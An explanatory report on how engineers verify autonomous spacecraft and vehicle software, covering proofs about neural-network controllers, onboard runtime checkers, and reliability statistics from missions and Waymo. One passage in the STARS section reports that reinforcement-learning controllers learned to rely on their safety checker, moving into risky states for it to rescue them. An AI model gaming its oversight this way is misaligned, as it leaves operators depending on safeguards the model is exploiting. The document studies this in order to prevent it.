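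The examples are small. For an uncrewed aircraft, the researchers checked three of the rules pilots must follow, such as turning right to avoid a head-on collision. Cardoso and colleagues describe a later extension of the satellite work to four spacecraft exploring asteroids. Fisher and colleagues had not yet looked closely at agents that make new plans or learn, so their method doesn't solve how to verify a planner.

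### Neural-network controllers

An engineer can read an agent's beliefs but not what a neural network has learned, so verifiers calculate limits on the network's outputs for a whole range of inputs.

Suppose a network has one input, between −1 and 1, and two units. One outputs the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The other reverses the sign of a negative input and outputs zero for a positive one. The network adds the two outputs to get a torque command, which must never exceed 1.5. Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so a verifier that bounds each unit separately can prove only that the total is at most 2. If it splits the input range at zero, one of the units always outputs zero in each half, so the total is at most 1 and the verifier can prove that the network stays within its limit.

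This method is called branch and bound. Each split creates more cases, and a network with 192 units of this type could require checking more than 10^57 of them in the worst case. Good verifiers avoid most of these cases by splitting only where their limits are too loose. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a contest in which eleven teams submitted such tools, but still call neural network verification an open problem.

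Even a correct calculation can leave doubt near a limit, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers whereas computers round them. If the torque limit is 1.5, one calculation might give 1.49999 and another 1.50001. When a tool claimed to have found a violation but the organisers' own run of the network fell short of one by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got full points. However, the organisers did not treat the result as disproving another tool's claim that the network was safe.

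The contest mostly concerns networks in isolation. A spacecraft controller is harder to verify because each command changes the spacecraft's state, which then becomes the network's next input. A verifier has to calculate a region containing every state the spacecraft might reach after one step, then use that region as the starting point for the next. The regions are usually a little too large, and the excess builds up. Eventually a region may include an unsafe state that the spacecraft could never reach.

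Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, extend branch and bound to the network and the vehicle together. They report a significant improvement over earlier tools, but they say that existing tools can't yet handle the networks and motion of real autonomy applications. Their test problems show the scale of current research:

- Attitude control had six state variables, a network with three layers of 64 units, and 30 control steps.
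- Spacecraft docking had four state variables and a network with two layers of 256 units.
- A four-rotor drone had 12 state variables.

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a similar docking problem, in which a 12-kilogram spacecraft moves in two dimensions. Position and velocity are described by two variables each. A conventional controller provides basic control, and a neural network adds a correction. Real docking also involves the third dimension and the attitude of both craft.

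The networks in these examples are large enough to be realistic. Hobbs and colleagues write that networks trained for this kind of control usually have two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 units. The length of time may be a bigger obstacle than network size. A controller that updates five times a second takes 30 steps in six seconds, whereas Hobbs and colleagues' pointing test in orbit lasted more than 20 minutes, though their network issued targets less often.

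They judged formal verification impractical for complex spacecraft control and relied on testing for their own network. Before the flight, they ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor, and eight tests that included more of the satellite's hardware. Other researchers try to build the limits into the network during training. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes methods that guarantee, with some probability, that a trained network will respect given logical rules.

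### What a proof assumes

All of these proofs assume that the model is accurate enough and that the property is the one the mission needs. Checking these assumptions is validation, and a larger proof or a faster computer doesn't remove the need for it. Leahy and colleagues point out that engineers often verify a model because the real system is too complex, and that nobody can model unknown features of the environment.

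Engineers had formally verified Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station, but on the station it developed a fault in which engineers could not distinguish joint sensor problems from high torque. Its control system froze as a precaution and waited for instructions from Houston, according to Cardoso and colleagues. The proofs may still have been correct for the properties they covered.

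A proof can still make validation easier by making its assumptions explicit. Suppose engineers had proved that Schiaparelli's navigation software would work as long as its sensor flag lasted no more than 15 milliseconds. The proof would have been valid, and the lander would still have crashed, because the flag lasted longer. But the engineers would have known to check the 15-millisecond limit, and they could have measured the flag's duration on a test bench before launch.

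## Checking each decision on board before it is carried out

A spacecraft can use a planner that nobody has fully verified if a simpler program checks each of the planner's decisions before the craft acts on it. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance, and it lets them concentrate their tests and proofs on the checker. In the battery example, the checker would add up the energy that a plan needs and reject the plan if the battery held less. It wouldn't need to check how the planner ranked the observations. JPL's engineers did much the same on the ground when they reviewed Claude's routes for Perseverance, but an onboard checker doesn't have to wait for a reply from Earth.

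### Stopping in time

The planner or controller proposes an action, and the checker predicts the state the craft would be in afterward. If that state meets a safety condition, the craft carries out the action; otherwise it carries out a backup action. A craft can be well clear of an obstacle but already moving too fast to stop, so the safety condition has to require that the backup would still work from the predicted state.

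Suppose a small satellite is approaching a dead one to inspect it. It is 42 metres away and closing at 0.5 metres per second. Its thrusters can speed it up or slow it down by at most 0.005 metres per second each second, and it must never come within 10 metres. The backup is to brake as hard as possible, which takes this distance:

stopping distance = (closing speed)² / (2 × maximum deceleration)

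At 0.5 metres per second, that is 25 metres. Every ten seconds, the control software proposes what to do for the next ten.

| Proposed action | Distance after 10 s (m) | Speed after 10 s (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Closest approach (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 37.25 | 0.45 | 20.25 | 17 |
| Coast | 37 | 0.50 | 25 | 12 |
| Accelerate | 36.75 | 0.55 | 30.25 | 6.5 |

The checker allows the craft to brake or coast, but if the software proposes accelerating, the craft brakes instead. Braking is certain to work at that point, because the checker accepted the previous action only after confirming that braking would still work afterward. The same reasoning applies at every step, so a craft that starts in a safe state stays in one, whatever the software proposes. Engineers can prove this without knowing how the software selects actions.

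The guarantee depends on a correct estimate of the craft's state. If the closing speed is really 0.6 metres per second, a craft that coasts for ten seconds will need all of the remaining 36 metres to stop, and will touch the other satellite. The limit also has to be right. If a solar panel on the dead satellite sticks out 15 metres, a craft that plans to stop at 12 metres will hit it. And the backup has to work when the checker triggers it. If half the thrusters have failed, the craft needs 50 metres to stop after coasting but has only 37, and it hits the satellite at about 0.25 metres per second.

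Engineers can allow for small errors by adding margins, for example by assuming the highest speed consistent with the sensor readings. Margins help little against an error as large as Schiaparelli's. The lander's software calculated a negative altitude while the lander was still kilometres up, and a checker using the same altitude would have let it release the parachute.

### Four layers on Earth Observing-1

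NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite relied on several checkers. Its autonomy software, the Autonomous Sciencecraft, searched the satellite's pictures for events such as eruptions and floods, and its planner rearranged the schedule to photograph them again. On 7 May 2004 the software detected unusual heat at Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica. It dropped a planned picture of Stromboli and photographed Erebus again six and a half hours after the first picture. According to *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2006), this would normally have taken 12 to 26 days with people making the decision.

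The team could not run enough tests to be confident in this software. *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*, by Chien, Cichy and colleagues, describes each test with 38 quantities. Even if each quantity could only be normal or failed, there would be about 275 billion combinations, and the team could do only about 2,400 runs in the two months it had. It therefore arranged the software so that each layer checked the one above. The planner checked requests from the image analysis, the executive checked the planner's activities, and the satellite's original flight software checked every command, including those from the ground.

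To decide what to check, specialists in each of the satellite's subsystems listed ways wrong commands could harm it, more than 80 in all according to Chien. For each hazard, the team considered a safeguard in every layer and built all those that took reasonable effort. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) gives two examples.

| Layer | Instrument overheats because it stays on too long | Instrument is exposed to the Sun |
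|---|---|---|
| Ground operators | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command soon enough | Check where the craft points whenever the covers are open |
| Planner | Schedules "on" and "off" together, within the time limit | Schedules turns only while the covers are closed |
| Executive | Switches the instrument off if it has been on too long | Refuses to start a turn if the covers are open |
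| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the craft into safe mode |

Four layers are much safer than one if they don't share the same errors, but on Earth Observing-1 they shared some. The team generated part of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's model. This saved work, but an error in the model would also produce a wrong check. An example in the paper by Chien, Cichy and colleagues shows how this could happen. The text says that the cover of one instrument must be open during a calibration, but the model printed below it requires the cover to be closed, and so does the check that the team generated from the model. This may only be a slip in the text, but if the model is wrong, comparing it with the check would not reveal the error.

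The flight software was more independent. It was older than the autonomy software and ran on the main computer, while the autonomy software ran on the data recorder's processor, according to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*. The team also planned to hand over control gradually. At first the autonomy software would run on the satellite with its commands blocked, and people on the ground would review what it would have done.

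### What went wrong in orbit

Tran and colleagues describe four anomalies from the first year or so. In April 2004 a bug in the flight software's time code made the executive treat a step in preparing a picture for analysis as failed, although it had succeeded. The executive therefore blocked the first analysis, and the planner deleted a second one scheduled for an hour later.

In July 2004 the executive blocked a scheduled downlink. Its model required the transceiver (the radio) to show the right voltage and current before it was switched on, but these readings are meaningful only once the transceiver is on. Tests had not revealed the mistake because the team's testbed had no transceiver and always simulated the readings for one that was already on. Operators started the downlink by hand. The model also allowed the recorder to be erased only after a successful downlink, so the executive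 blocked the erasure too, which protected the pictures.

In January 2005 the planner cancelled a contact with the ground. Operators had made an unscheduled contact hours earlier and switched the transceiver on themselves. The next contact in the plan began by switching the transceiver on, which the planner's model didn't allow if it was already on. The planner resolved the conflict by deleting the contact. The operators later switched the transceiver off, but the planner didn't restore the contact because there was too little time left.

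In the February 2005 anomaly, which did no harm, the processor was so busy that the executive didn't register that an instrument cover had closed and sent the command to close it again.

All four were false alarms in some sense, because the software reacted to a failure or conflict that wasn't there. The mission lost some image analysis and a contact but suffered no damage. Tran and colleagues report that errors in the models of the spacecraft were the most common kind of anomaly, partly because the team had no accurate testbed. These accounts are better evidence of the checks' drawbacks than of their benefit, because none describes a check stopping a command that would have harmed the satellite.

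Chien and colleagues describe another source of false alarms. If a device due to switch on at 10 a.m. came on slightly early, the planner counted its power twice, once from the sensors and once from the schedule. In the worst case, the planner would then delete later activities to make up for a shortage that didn't exist.

The team removed the rules that had caused the July and January anomalies. The July rule was wrong. The January rule described the transceiver more strictly than necessary, and the team judged that removing it put the satellite at no risk. But false alarms can pressure a team to weaken its checks, so someone has to review each removal as carefully as the original rule.

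The software completed its formal validation in May 2004 and had taken more than 3,000 further sets of observations by August 2005. It became the satellite's main operations system in November 2004 and kept that role until the mission ended in 2017.

### A verifier for changed plans

The executive on Earth Observing-1 checked each command just before sending it, so it might find a problem only after half the plan had run. Mussot, Dal Zilio and colleagues (2020) propose checking a whole changed plan before any of it starts, in *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites*. Their Telecommand Verifier is for Earth-observation satellites that mostly run timed sequences sent from the ground.

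Such a satellite would receive short requests, such as one to download a picture. Its software would expand each request into up to eleven commands and merge them into the existing schedule. Merging them well is a difficult planning problem because rescheduling one picture can lengthen the turn the satellite must make before the next. Mussot and colleagues expect that proving the merging software safe would be very complex. They treat its output as coming from an "untrusted source" and check only the finished sequence of commands.

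The verifier contains a small model of each device. For example, the modulator, which prepares signals for transmission, can be off, on, or changing between the two, and each change takes a known time. A command to switch on the modulator is valid only if the modulator is off and the amplifier is already on. The verifier steps through the sequence of commands, tracks the state of every device, and rejects the whole sequence if a command breaks a rule. It would reject a sequence that takes a picture while the satellite is in its Sun-pointing mode, because this could damage the camera.

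Mussot and colleagues want the verifier to be sound, meaning that every sequence it accepts is safe, or at least as safe as one from the ground. They also want it to be as complete as possible, meaning that it accepts most safe sequences. Engineers can aim to prove soundness, but the satellite also needs a fairly complete verifier to get much work done, since one that rejected every sequence would be sound but useless.

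The verifier is small enough for people to review. Three pages of requirements became a two-page model, which the team could compare with the requirements in a day. A program then translates the model into Lustre, a programming language, and a certified compiler turns that into code for the satellite. The translation into Lustre has not been proved correct, so people would have to review its output as well.

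Verification is also easier here because a satellite's devices take predictable times to switch on and off, which lets the verifier calculate each device's state at every moment of the plan. The verifier does not check which memory address a command reads or where the camera points, so a plan to photograph the wrong city would pass. Mussot and colleagues applied their method to the specification of a research platform and do not report using it in flight.

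### Clearance checks on Perseverance

A rover can't predict a drive this precisely, because it discovers much of the terrain on the way. Perseverance's navigation software therefore repeats its checks as the rover moves. It maps the ground ahead from camera images, compares candidate paths, and rejects those on which the rover's body would not safely clear the rocks beneath it. If no path passes, the rover stops, which is usually safe.

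Perseverance used this software for about 18.6 of the roughly 20 kilometres covered in Verma and colleagues' comparison of self-navigated drives with those planned by people. That is more than 90 per cent, though the share may differ for the whole mission.

A clearance check depends on what the cameras can see, so it would probably not have caught the mostly buried rocks that jammed Perseverance's wheels. It also can't test whether the route leads anywhere useful, so people still choose the destination and the software finds a safe way there.

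### Filters for learned controllers

Neural networks that control a spacecraft's motion need a faster kind of check. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed one in its three-year STARS programme. The team studied a hypothetical mission much like the braking example, in which one or more satellites fly around another to inspect it. The networks learned to steer by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error in simulation with rewards for good results. The team also tried to prove a network safe directly, but succeeded only for a simple docking problem.

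STARS used two kinds of checker. A switching checker replaces an unsafe command with the backup. If the network in the example commands full acceleration, the craft brakes. An optimising checker looks for the safe command closest to the network's. In the example, the craft could accelerate at about 37 per cent of full thrust and still stop exactly 10 metres away. This interferes less with the network, but the checker has to solve a small mathematical problem at every step.

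Hobbs and colleagues write that the system can enforce 14 safety rules at once, although their list contains 11. The rules cover such things as collisions, speed, temperature, battery charge and contact with the ground. The team could not express a cap on total fuel use in the form that the optimising checker needs, so they enforced that rule by switching instead.

The braking example left out orbital drift. Two satellites at rest relative to each other normally start to drift because their orbits differ slightly, so stopping 12 metres away is safe only for a while. Another STARS rule requires that if the thrusters fail, the craft's natural motion will not cause a collision for an extended period. One good option is an elliptical path around the other satellite, which the craft can follow without using fuel.

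Adding rules makes it more likely that two will conflict. For example, the craft might be able to reach a ground station only by turning in a direction that points its sensor at the Sun. The programme's prototype interface lets operators rank the rules, change their limits or switch them off. This is useful when a mission changes, but the craft's safety then depends on the operators' settings. The team had not yet studied how well operators use the interface.

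The programme also found that some networks trained with a checker came to depend on it. They moved into risky states, where the checker took over, instead of learning to behave safely. The team could prevent this by penalising the network during training each time the checker stepped in. Frequent interventions therefore don't necessarily mean that the task is dangerous, since the network may have learned to rely on the checker.

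### From simulation to orbit

A network that grew out of this research later flew on a small satellite. Hobbs and colleagues tested it using their framework for spacecraft autonomy, in stages that each replaced more of the simulation with real equipment. They criticise traditional tests that play recorded data to the software and confirm only that it runs on the flight computer. Each command from a network changes its next sensor readings, so a small mistake can grow over several steps. Recorded data can't show this, so every stage feeds the network the results of its own commands.

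The first stage is a simple simulation based on textbook equations. It runs quickly enough for thousands of trials, including automated searches for conditions that make the network fail. The second is a more detailed simulation that includes effects such as actuators reaching their limits. The team then ran the network on the flight processor while a simulator stood in for the rest of the satellite. This stage showed that the network issued targets too often and exposed an error in how the software calculated them. The next stage added a copy of the satellite's attitude control board. Engineers could also have introduced faults here, such as a broken sensor, but had not yet done so.

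The framework includes two kinds of test that the team did not report for this network. The first uses robotic arms, drones or low-friction platforms to move physical models in imitation of motion in space. It is most useful for testing cameras, which the network didn't use. In the second, people try out the interface they would use to supervise the software.

In orbit, the network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. After about 1,250 seconds it could no longer do both, so it correctly turned the sensor away from the chosen direction to keep it clear of the Sun. The simulated attitude was mostly within 5 degrees of the attitude in flight, and the largest differences came while the satellite was settling after big turns.

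Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. But they made these comparisons after the flight, starting the simulations from the satellite's actual initial state, which nobody could have known precisely beforehand. The comparisons are good evidence that the simulators represent this satellite well, though one test of one network is much weaker evidence of how that network would behave in other situations.

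The team also tried a watchdog, a statistical model that uses the network's internal activity to estimate whether the network will keep meeting its requirements. The team fitted the watchdog to simulated data and applied it to data from the flight. Its estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the sensor left the permitted range. A warning that early would give another controller time to take over. However, the flight resembled the training data by the watchdog's measure of novelty, so the result doesn't show how well the watchdog would work in unfamiliar conditions.

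The flight results don't yet show how well a checker performs. The framework recommends guardrails, its name for runtime assurance, but Hobbs and colleagues leave the description and analysis of the guardrails' performance to future work. They report that the network avoided the Sun when it needed to, but testing the checker would require the network to propose something unsafe.

They also explain that a checker can do less if it only has access to the upper layers of control. If it can change only the attitude target, it cannot limit torque directly and tends to step in more often than necessary. It can make smaller corrections if it can change the commands to the wheels or thrusters, but different companies may have built the layers, and the checker's designers may not have access to all of them.

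### Why learned control began with attitude

The University of Würzburg has also tested learned attitude control in orbit, one control layer below the network that Hobbs and colleagues flew. Its network, also trained by reinforcement learning, sent commands directly to the reaction wheels and to magnetorquers, electromagnets that turn a satellite by pushing against Earth's magnetic field.

Hobbs and colleagues suggest that early experiments controlled only attitude because it is simpler to train for and safer to test. A network that controls only attitude handles three directions of rotation, while one that also controls position must handle three directions of movement too. A badly pointed satellite may lose power from its solar panels or contact with the ground, but these risks are more manageable than the risk of a collision, which could happen if a satellite moves the wrong way.

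Attitude control also suits runtime assurance. A craft that has turned the wrong way can usually turn back, and engineers can use a conventional controller, based on decades of theory, as the backup. A planner has no backup on board that is as well understood. This helps to explain why neural networks could enter spacecraft control at its lowest levels, where verification is strongest, while decisions about what to do next mostly stay on the ground. Success in attitude control is therefore only modest evidence that the same approach would work for planners.

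In all of this work, engineers train the network on the ground, so they can test the finished network before they send it up. Hobbs and colleagues expect that satellites may eventually train networks on board. That would leave less opportunity for testing, and safety would depend heavily on watchdogs and guardrails.

### Safe plans can still be bad plans

A rover that stayed parked all day and took no photographs would pass every safety check. Engineers could add a rule about scientific value, but the checker would need criteria for which observations are worth making, and it would become almost as hard to verify as the planner. Mission teams therefore still have to test whether a planner makes good decisions, though they can accept weaker evidence if a bad decision would lose an observation and not the spacecraft.

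A checker that blocks decisions too often can cancel out the benefit of autonomy. Mussot and colleagues estimate that a satellite may need hours or days to recover after its protective systems interrupt a plan. Ludwig, Tuohy and colleagues write in *An Architecture for Trusted Long-Duration Satellite Autonomy* that recovery can take days or weeks. Suppose an onboard planner raises a mission's output by 10 per cent, about the gain reported for Perseverance's planner, and each false alarm stops work for five days. One false alarm every 50 days would cancel the gain.

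A milder backup would reduce this drawback. Ludwig and colleagues are designing software that would keep a satellite working when something goes wrong, for instance by choosing tasks that need gentler turns if a reaction wheel becomes stiff. They would let it take only actions that are reversible or have limited, well-understood consequences, so it could not permanently switch to a spare wheel. The decision-making part was still only a design. The software would also need more verification than safe mode, because engineers would have to show that the satellite could keep working safely in each reduced state.

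Some manoeuvres, such as landing and orbit insertion, have no safe backup. Runtime assurance gives its strongest guarantee to craft that can stop and wait, such as rovers. People on Earth could also make a rover's decisions, but an onboard checker is faster because the rover waits for them only when the checker rejects what its software proposes.

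## How much operating experience a reliability claim needs

Engineers can also test whether autonomy software is reliable by using it and counting the failures. The count includes problems that nobody thought to simulate, and engineers don't need to understand how the software works to do the counting. This method takes a long time if failures are rare. Driverless cars have now covered enough miles to support strong claims about injury crashes, but the operating experience of a single Mars rover can support only modest claims about its planner.

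### The rule of three

Suppose a planner has the same probability p of failing every day, and a failure on one day makes a failure on another day neither more nor less likely. The probability of n days in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a long run of good days becomes. Statisticians often draw the line at the value of p for which the run would have had only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

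(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three. After 100 days without a failure it gives 3 per cent, and the exact answer is 2.95 per cent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

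To claim less than one failure in 1,000 Martian days, a team needs about 3,000 Martian days without a failure, or 8.4 Earth years. A single failure in that time raises the requirement to about 4,740 Martian days, or 13 Earth years. Perseverance's planner has been in use since October 2023, a period of about 1,070 Martian days. Even if it had run every day without a serious failure, its record would only support a claim of less than one failure in about 350 Martian days.

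Some systems have to be far more reliable. A claim of less than one failure in a billion hours needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take one machine running continuously 342,000 years. A million machines running for an hour a day could do it in just over eight years.

The rule also assumes that the software and its surroundings stay the same. Three thousand days of operation on a flat crater floor are poor evidence of reliability on a steep delta. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only for the tested version of the software. A rover team that changed its planner once a year and restarted the count each time could never claim a failure rate lower than about one failure in 118 days.

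### Using what engineers already know

Applying the rule strictly means treating a planner that has passed years of testing like one written last week. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) criticises this kind of caution and recommends using all the available information. Bayesian methods do this by starting with a prior, a probability that expresses what engineers believed before the trial, and updating it with the results.

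Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure before launch that a planner has no serious fault, and think that a fault, if there is one, would cause a failure on average one day in 100. After 300 days without a failure, the probability of a fault falls from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. If the fault would cause a failure only one day in 1,000, the probability falls only to 7.6 per cent. A short trial is good at ruling out frequent failures, but confidence about rare ones still comes almost entirely from what the engineers believed before launch.

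According to *Safety Case Templates*, a strong prior could reduce the testing an autonomous vehicle needs to a feasible amount. But someone has to justify the prior, and for a planner that means relying on the same tests and proofs whose limits made operating experience attractive.

### Software that nobody can test for long enough

The classic case against measuring very high reliability is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA. They considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. At that rate, engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

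Engineers normally fix each bug they find, but using the trend to predict the repaired program's reliability doesn't help much. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent as programmers removed the first six bugs. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

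The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, apparently because programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. Engineers would still have to test for just as long to show that joint failures are rare enough. Layered checks that share part of a model, as those on Earth Observing-1 did, could also fail together.

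Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the limit in another way the same year. If all we know about a program is that it has run for a certain time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. A rover's planner is slow in this sense because it plans about a day's activities at a time. At four hours per simulated day, ten copies of JPL's testbed for Perseverance could run 3,000 simulated days in 50 real ones. That could be enough to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 days, but only if someone judges all 3,000 results and the simulated days resemble the real ones in kind and frequency. If they don't, the team will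 have measured the planner's reliability under conditions that differ from those on Mars. Monte Carlo landing tests have the same weakness.

### What to do when testing can't settle it

Butler and Finelli see two choices, both of which they dislike. Engineers can lower the reliability requirement to a level they can measure, or give up on measuring whether a system meets it. Johnson and Butler took up the second choice in *Design for Validation*, which calls for designs simple enough for engineers to analyse mathematically, with few interacting parts. A NASA page that Butler curated contains the stronger claim that "we have no choice" but to use formal methods for life-critical systems.

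That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. If nobody can measure a failure rate as low as one per billion hours, nobody can measure whether formal methods achieve it either. Butler and Finelli accept this in their paper, writing that the choice between formal verification and voting programs has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments. There are good reasons to prove what one can, but a proof doesn't establish the failure rate.

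The argument also does not cover every system. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli place the difficult region below one failure in 10 million hours. A rate of one failure in 1,000 Martian days, or about 25,000 hours, is well within the range they consider measurable, but measuring it for a rover's planner is difficult because only one rover is accumulating operating hours.

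In 2016, the American vehicle safety specialists Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner proposed releasing self-driving road vehicles in phases, starting in easy conditions, because testing alone could not cover enough miles. Companies would collect some of the evidence after release. Koopman and Wagner also proposed separating the complicated driving software from a simpler safety monitor, much like the onboard checkers on spacecraft.

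### How driverless cars collected their evidence

Leahy and colleagues point out that learning from use requires operating unverified systems for a long time to collect enough statistics. Waymo, which grew out of a Google project that began in 2009, made this more tolerable by first putting a person at the wheel who could take over. It then removed the person in a few places and expanded from there. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman notes that critics used to fault the company for growing more slowly than its rivals, but that its caution later looked wise.

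A person at the wheel limits harm during testing, but when that person intervenes, engineers can't be certain what the car would have done otherwise. The strongest evidence therefore comes from driving with nobody at the wheel. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026, and it publishes its crash data and the figures for human drivers in the same areas.

The distance needed to support a reliability claim varies widely by outcome. The table applies the rule of three to each outcome, using Waymo's figures for human drivers except in the last row, where it uses the US traffic death rate for 2013. That rate can be calculated from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

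| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to show a lower rate | Waymo's rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 0.67 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 0.29 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 0.01 |
| Death | 0.011 | 275 million | Not given separately |

Waymo's cars have had crashes of the first three kinds, so Waymo needed more miles than the table shows, but it has driven enough to support a claim about each kind. It reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. The 95 per cent figure is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

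The evidence about deaths alone is much weaker. Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles, but if one of those three crashes killed someone, Waymo would need about 435 million to show a death rate below the 2013 average. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems* repeats an estimate by the research organisation RAND that showing a rate 20 per cent below the human one would take about 5 billion miles. Cars that were exactly 20 per cent safer would have about 43 deaths on average over that distance.

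A growing fleet can cover these distances faster. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver. Waymo has since covered most of the required distance in a small fraction of that time, including roughly 90 to 100 million miles in the first half of 2026.

### Objections to the comparison

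Waymo produced its figures itself. In a January 2026 Bloomberg article, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, the journalist David Zipper considered the question open and said that even if the technology proved safer, there were many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* considered it settled, although someone interviewed for the article conceded that the analysis would be more credible if Waymo hadn't done it.

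In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published a more independent analysis comparing Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile of the kind people would normally report to the police. This figure is consistent with Waymo's larger reductions because it includes crashes in which nobody was hurt. The study largely answers the objection about who did the analysis, but IIHS warns that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

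Human drivers report crashes less completely than Waymo does. US regulators estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. The correction relies on a national estimate, which may be wrong for particular cities. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which airbags deploy, so those comparisons may be slightly unfair to Waymo.

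The comparison group also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so some of the advantage might come from new cars with good brakes and driver aids. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested this with claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports their finding that Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so the age of the cars explains very little. Nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers, so Waymo can't calculate their crash rate.

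Empty cars are a more serious problem, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied federal crash reports from all US operators and found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, 28 per cent injured someone, but this rose to 44 per cent when a passenger was aboard. The figure for human drivers was 66 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap between driverless and human-driven crashes.

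As a rough check, suppose every Waymo car had carried a passenger and injury crashes had increased in the same proportion, from 28 to 44. Waymo's injury rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, still 72 per cent below the human rate. Jang's figures are based on only 167 driverless crashes and don't match Waymo's definitions exactly, but the correction would have to be several times larger to eliminate Waymo's advantage.

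Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Almost half of its injury crashes are rear-end collisions, where its reduction is only 48 per cent, compared with 96 per cent at intersections. Jang's results suggest that other drivers run into driverless cars much more often than the reverse. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. Sudden braking by the driverless cars could produce the same pattern. Jang looked for signs of it by checking whether the cars were stopped unusually often when hit from behind, and found none.

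### What the record covers

Waymo's figures for human drivers leave out freeways, and its cities get very little snow. *Assured Autonomy*, a 2020 workshop report, warns that an argument for a system's safety is useful only in the context it was made for. Waymo's crash record is therefore very good evidence about safety on city streets in mild weather, but much weaker evidence about safety in a Minneapolis snowstorm.

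The evidence is also mostly about one company. Waymo was involved in 455 of the 576 driverless crashes that Jang identified from 2021 to 2024. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulation and track tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system showed only six of the 14 skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The tests also revealed dangerous situations that the researchers had not known about.

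Waymo changed its software over the course of the 271.3 million miles, so they are better evidence about how it decides that a new version is ready than about any single version. Before each release, Waymo makes this decision using a safety case, a structured argument, supported by test results and other evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The crash figures collected afterward show whether these decisions turned out well. A good record across many versions is some reason to trust the next one, though a bad update could still make the whole fleet less safe overnight.

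### A robot behind a fence

Factories use a simpler way to protect people from robots. Leahy and colleagues note that an assembly plant controls a robot's surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict everything the robot will do. A fence also protects people if the prediction is wrong.

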